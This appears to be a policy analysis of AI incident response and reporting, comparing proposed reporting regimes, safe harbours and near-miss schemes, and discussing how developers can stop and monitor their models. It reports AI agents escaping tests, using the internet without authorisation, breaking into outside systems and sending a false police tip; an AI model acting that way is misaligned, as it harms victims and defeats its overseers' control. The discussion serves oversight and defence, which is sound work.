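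Kathy Hsu proposes a stricter standard in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026). She wants organisations to agree before an exercise on what counts as success, then record how long each decision took, whether containment worked and whether partners received evidence they could use. If a responder can't reach anyone with the authority to act, the exercise should record that as a finding. The next exercise should check that the repair worked, because a closed ticket doesn't show that the problem is fixed.

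An AI company could test how much it depends on key people by starting three copies of a harmless model, one of them under a misleading name, and asking the night engineer to find and stop them all. The researcher who knows the model best would have orders not to answer the phone. If the engineer finds only two copies, the company has learned that its night staff may not be able to stop every copy without the researcher, a problem that a discussion around a table would probably have missed.

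For years before its 2021 outage, Facebook had run "storm" exercises, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. This practice helped engineers restore the load gradually after the outage, when a sudden surge could have caused new crashes. But none of the exercises had simulated what happened in 2021, the loss of the entire network between data centres.

### Secrecy against readiness

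Companies have good reasons to limit who knows about an unreleased model. A rival could hire anyone who knows about it, and a spy could deceive them. But limiting who knows also leaves fewer people able to respond to an incident.

The table continues the example of the 3 a.m. phone call. It adds an invented 0.5% chance that any one person with full access will cause a leak in a given year, deliberately or not.

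| People with full access | Chance that somebody answers at 3 a.m. | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 22% |

Increasing the number of people who know how the system works from one to five greatly improves the company's readiness and adds two percentage points to the risk of a leak. Going from five to 50 adds a lot of risk for almost no benefit. The real numbers will differ, but the pattern probably won't, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify relying on one or two people, though it is a fair reason not to tell everyone.

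Most responders don't need full access. To stop a model, an engineer needs its internal name, its locations, the stop command and a warning about what it can do. She doesn't need to copy its weights or know how the company trained it. A developer could let 20 people stop a secret model and only five copy it.

An intruder who stole the power to stop runs could shut down the company's research or its monitoring. But the company can reverse a wrongful stop, unlike a theft of the weights. Keeping the names of the 20 in a log and requiring two people to stop the monitors would remove much of the remaining risk.

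### Would AI agents reduce the dependency?

AI agents could do some of this work, and governments are encouraging it. In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 senior executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and CrowdStrike to a half-day exercise at the Pentagon. Its purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

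An AI agent can search millions of job records at 3 a.m. for the run that used a particular network address. Without it, the company might need the one engineer who knows where the records are. Hugging Face's investigators got through their logs in hours with a model's help. Agents should help most when a company has recorded the facts but scattered them across dozens of systems. They can't look up something a researcher never wrote down, such as why she turned off a safeguard.

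Some of the dependency would move to the people who maintain the response agent, who know which records it can't read and what it tends to get wrong. The company would also depend on the agent's supplier, whose safety filters might block the logs, as happened to Hugging Face. A government order could cut off access to the model entirely, as one did for Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

A developer might well build its response agent on its best model, which could be the model the agent needs to stop. Shutting down the model would then shut down the agent too, much as Facebook's outage disabled its repair tools. The agent would probably also share the model's weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues took this risk when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate agents that included copies of Sol.

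Response agents are probably still worth having, because a company can choose who maintains them and put those people on call, but it may not learn which researcher it depends on until an incident begins. The agent should use a different model from the one under investigation, on separate machines, and a person should be able to stop a run without the agent. Engineers will forget how to do this if the agent handles every routine alarm, so the company should hold some drills with the agent switched off.

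## Which reforms have been proposed, and would they have helped?

A company can name deputies, hold drills and print a list of its running models, and still not tell anyone when an agent escapes. Most of the reforms proposed in 2025 and 2026 would make companies report sooner and give governments more power to act on the reports. Few would have done much to shorten the longest delays of 2026, which came before the developer had noticed anything wrong.

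### One agency, told within a day

The most detailed proposal, Ortega's *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), predates those incidents. It draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose a serious threat. The developer might claim that the model can't help an amateur attack the power grid. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident.

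This definition is attractive because the developer does the hard thinking in advance. The OECD asks whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, which is hard for a night shift with no expert on water plants to judge. Checking the event against a list of written claims is easier. The definition also covers failures that hurt nobody, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 a Connecticut nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was imminent.

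The proposal's weakness is that a developer can reduce the number of reportable incidents by making fewer claims. To prevent this, Ortega tentatively suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims.

The developer would have to notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident, through a phone line or inbox that somebody monitors at all hours. The agency would then coordinate containment where necessary. In Ortega's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering this, and the agency warns the grid's operator and gives the criminal's network addresses to the police.

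Twenty days later, with the danger over, the agency investigates. It can demand the full logs and access to the model, and it discovers a new way to get past the safeguards. It then orders this developer and others to test their models against that method. In aviation, one body investigates accidents and another writes the safety rules. Ortega would give both jobs to a single agency, which might be reluctant to conclude that its own rules were at fault.

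Ortega leaves several questions open, including how developers should look for incidents, what to do about open-weight models and whether the government has the skills to investigate. The regime covers only models that the public can already use, so it would have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Ortega notes, however, that developers could in principle write a case for internal use too.

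### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank on AI policy, published its recommendations in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. It wants lawmakers in the EU and the American states to amend the reporting rules they already have:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
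4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to an agent.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation fills the biggest gap in Ortega's regime. The third addresses OpenAI's role in setting the terms of its own review, which it agreed with the reviewers nine days after linking its agents to Hugging Face. With a standing arrangement, reviewers could start the next day. The White House accord may produce a similar arrangement, since its task force and the companies agreed on 3 December to an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But auditors hired by a company still depend on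 it for access and fees.

None of the seven recommendations would require anyone to tell the affected party. The haulage firm would benefit from better tracing if it had noticed the intruder, and from lessons that reached it months later.

### Dividing up the first 72 hours

A third proposal, circulated online in August 2026 as a draft for criticism, is about who does what after a developer notices something strange.

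- In the first six hours, the developer saves the logs, records which version of the model was running, restricts access and pauses the model where possible. It tries not to settle on an explanation.
- By hour 24, it writes a preliminary report that separates what people saw from what they infer, ranks the possible explanations and records any disagreement. An independent evaluator with access to the evidence checks it.
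- By hour 48, officials decide whether to halt access, warn other developers or contact foreign governments. Experts advise them but don't make the choice.
- By hour 72, the public hears whether the model is paused, who is investigating and when to expect more. Technical details go only to people who need them.

The plan is right that a developer shouldn't certify its own account. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of an explanation it had published in July. An outside evaluator might have questioned that part at the start. Asking investigators to write down their disagreements is also useful and takes little effort.

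Its timetable, however, makes victims wait too long, because officials don't decide until the second day whether to give technical details to the people whose software is affected. OpenAI called Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before it understood how its agents had got them, and that call solved the case. A developer that waited for an evaluator and an official would have called a day or two later. Developers should call the victim within the first six hours and shouldn't need anyone's permission.

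### How the proposals compare

Other proposals address parts of the problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a federal hub for voluntary reports of serious risks and harms. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, which could warn officials before an incident.

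| Proposal | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Government power | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | 24 hours from discovery | One federal agency | Coordinate containment, investigate, order repairs | Not part of the proposal |
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including during tests | Not among the seven points | Existing state and EU authorities | Require investigations and follow up on repairs | Trial safe harbours |
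| 72-hour plan | A strange event inside a developer | Preliminary report by hour 24 | Independent evaluator, then officials | Halt access and issue warnings | Not part of the proposal |
| *Public Health Lens* | A clearly defined harm, such as harm to legal rights | 24 hours to 15 days | Public authorities | Mainly monitoring | Liability protection or "good faith" credit for near misses |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Serious risks and harms | None, since reports are voluntary | A federal hub | Analyse reports and set standards | Incentives to report |

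### Two late notices

The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a fair test of reporting deadlines, because OpenAI had documented it by 12 August 2026 but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July is a test of detection, because Anthropic didn't find it until late September.

The last row of the table shows what would happen if developers also had to review every test with live internet access within a week, then notify the affected party within 24 hours of finding something. This row is not one of the published proposals.

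| Reform | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega, as written | No effect, because the public couldn't use the model | Probably no effect, because a false tip doesn't threaten national security |
| Ortega, extended to tests | A US agency hears by 13 August, 28 days earlier | Little or no change |
| GovAI | A report is due, but the date depends on the deadline lawmakers choose | The same |
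| 72-hour plan | Officials decide by 14 August whether to send a warning, 27 days before OpenAI's email | Saves a few days at most |
| Weekly review and 24-hour notice | Services Australia hears by about 26 June, 76 days earlier | The police hear by about 26 July, some ten weeks earlier, if the review catches the tip |

Almost any deadline would have helped in the Medicare case. Even a 15-day deadline, the longest in *Public Health Lens*, would have brought the report forward by two weeks. But Ortega's report would go to an American agency, which would then have to find the right person in Canberra. Services Australia also took almost 36 hours to open an email after it arrived in its inbox.

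The published proposals apply once an incident has been discovered, which took Anthropic about ten weeks in the Philadelphia case. Ortega deliberately does not address how actively a developer should search. GovAI's rule on keeping data would at least preserve data to search, and better tracing might let a victim identify the agent without the developer's help. Neither would have helped detectives who never saw the tip because it went to spam.

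A duty to review is the obvious addition, but it might not work. Anthropic had scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts by early September and still hadn't identified the tip. A developer could also satisfy the rule with a poor search, so regulators would need to plant a few test cases in the logs and see whether the developer found them, much as airports send dummy weapons through their scanners.

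### When a report becomes evidence

A shorter deadline also makes a company write down what it knows before its lawyers have worked out the legal implications. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. According to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October.

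Such a demand covers incident notices. If the engineer in the haulage case writes at 4 a.m. that "we probably ignored an alert about this last week", the sentence will stay on file even if she turns out to be wrong. After one experience like that, a company's lawyers will want to approve every notice, and their review will use up the first hours.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. This makes it harder for the government to get candid information from companies, because they can't easily tell whether an official who asks for it in one role will use it in the other.

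As a rough model, a company that cares only about money will report an incident if the extra legal costs of a candid report are less than the expected penalty for hiding it. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance that somebody else exposes the incident if the company keeps quiet. To use invented figures, if a candid report added $20 million in legal costs and the chance of exposure were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million.

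Lawmakers can change any of the three numbers. If better tracing raised q to 50%, a penalty above $40 million would be enough. If a safe harbour also cut L to $5 million, the penalty would need to exceed only $10 million. GovAI's recommendations on tracing and on safe harbours would therefore work better together, and a safe harbour would achieve less without a real chance of exposure.

Companies don't behave quite like this. OpenAI had no safe harbour, yet by October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, blamed the Medicare delay on wanting more facts rather than on legal risk. He might prefer that explanation when facing a parliamentary inquiry, but no public evidence contradicts it. A safe harbour may do more to improve the content of companies' reports than to speed up reporting.

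### What pilots get in return for reporting

Aviation has the best-known safe harbour. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then publish warnings and make the reports available for research.

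The FAA promises not to use these reports to enforce its rules. If it learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the violation can still go on the pilot's record. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or incompetence, or any pilot the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

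Parts of this scheme would transfer poorly to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing the company's name from a report about 700 agents attacking a model-hosting site would not hide its identity. The scheme might work better for individual employees. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without authorisation, and work continued. A neutral body outside the company would have given the team's members someone else to tell.

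For developers, the closer model is a separate FAA programme for airlines. An airline can avoid a fine for a violation if it reports it before the FAA finds out, stops it at once and fixes the cause. The first condition would suit AI well, because there is no need to reward a company for confirming what a researcher has already published. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), some of this year's agent breakouts came to light only after independent researchers had discovered them.

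### What cyber law protects

American cyber law takes a different approach. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies when they share technical signs of an attack and when they carry out defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The Act also exempts the shared information from public records requests. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat, and when they share with the government, they generally have to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to be protected from lawsuits.

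The Act doesn't remove liability for the incident itself. If the developer in the haulage example shared its agent's network addresses, nobody could sue it for sharing them, but the haulage firm could still sue over the break-in.

Even this modest protection is in doubt, because the Act expires on 11 December 2026. Business groups want the annual defence bill to renew it for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal, but each company's lawyers would have to reassess the risk.

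### Would a safe harbour shield negligence?

The fear is that a careless company would report its failure, receive protection and carry on. This happened in aviation in March 2007, when Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 planes, then kept flying them for about another week with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. It later found cracks in six. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

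Southwest hadn't met the programme's conditions, because it hadn't stopped the violation. The programme failed here because an official was too friendly with the airline to enforce those conditions. AI regulators face a similar danger, because they need the developers' help to understand the models at all.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a safe harbour that would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Read narrowly, this means a plaintiff can't use the report, but a broader reading could mean that the haulage firm loses its claim because the developer promptly admitted fault, a result that would be hard to defend.

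The narrow version resembles CIRCIA, an American cyber reporting law whose final rule is still pending. CIRCIA will bar courts from using a company's report as evidence. A plaintiff could still use the logs, the emails and the engineer's testimony, so one with a good case would lose little. The protection should cover early warnings to the victim as well as to the government. A company that lies, delays or leaves the agent running should lose the protection.

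A narrow safe harbour could also coexist with tougher liability. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On its own, such a law would give developers more reason to prevent incidents but would discourage them from writing about them frankly. Protecting the early notice would make developers somewhat less reluctant to be frank, without weakening their reason to prevent incidents.

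Two other proposals use financial incentives instead of legal protection. IAPS suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer, jointly owned by the AI companies, that would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. Members who expect to share the cost of future break-ins would have a reason to examine past ones closely, but they would also have a shared interest in standards that all of them can easily meet.

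### Near misses, and how many there would be

The United crew's escape in 1974 shows why safety specialists value near misses. No one died, and knowing about it would have given the TWA crew nearly all the information they needed. Anthropic and Irregular had an AI equivalent when they mistakenly left hacking exercises connected to the internet. If either had reported the mistake before an agent used the connection, the report could have prevented several break-ins and prompted other developers to check their own machines.

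Hoefer adds that a collection of reports would show which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. That would help an on-call engineer decide which alerts justify stopping a run. Some researchers go further and want companies to report every incident, whatever its severity. Sidhu and colleagues explain that this is partly because harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total. They also warn that wider duties may burden both companies and authorities, especially if people have to read each report.

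The size of that burden is very uncertain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on the experience of nine other industries. The paper cites hospital studies in which 82% of safety events injured nobody, which is four to five harmless events for each harmful one. It also cites an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event.

Suppose AI agents cause 100 harmful incidents a year, which is probably an underestimate, and an official needs two hours to read each near-miss report.

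| Near misses per harmful incident | Reports in a year | Reading time | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 450 | 900 hours | About half a person |
| 300 | 30,000 | 60,000 hours | About 35 people |

Thirty-five people is nearly all of the EU unit that evaluates AI models, which had 36 staff in August 2026. But a government could employ that many. NASA's aviation scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts select the important ones for closer study.

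AI could produce far more reports than aviation does, because software can log every refused connection. A connection that the safeguards blocked as intended shouldn't count as a near miss, or the useful reports will be lost among millions of others. Developers could send monthly totals for routine events and a written report only when a safeguard failed or was missing. If the same gap might exist at another company, the report should go out within a day.

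The number of near misses reported would be a poor basis for ranking companies, since a developer that looks carefully will find more of them than one that doesn't look. If a regulator punished high totals, companies would soon report fewer near misses. The case for protecting those who report is therefore stronger for near misses than for break-ins. Nobody has been harmed, so the protection doesn't deprive any victim of a claim, and often only the company knows about the near miss.
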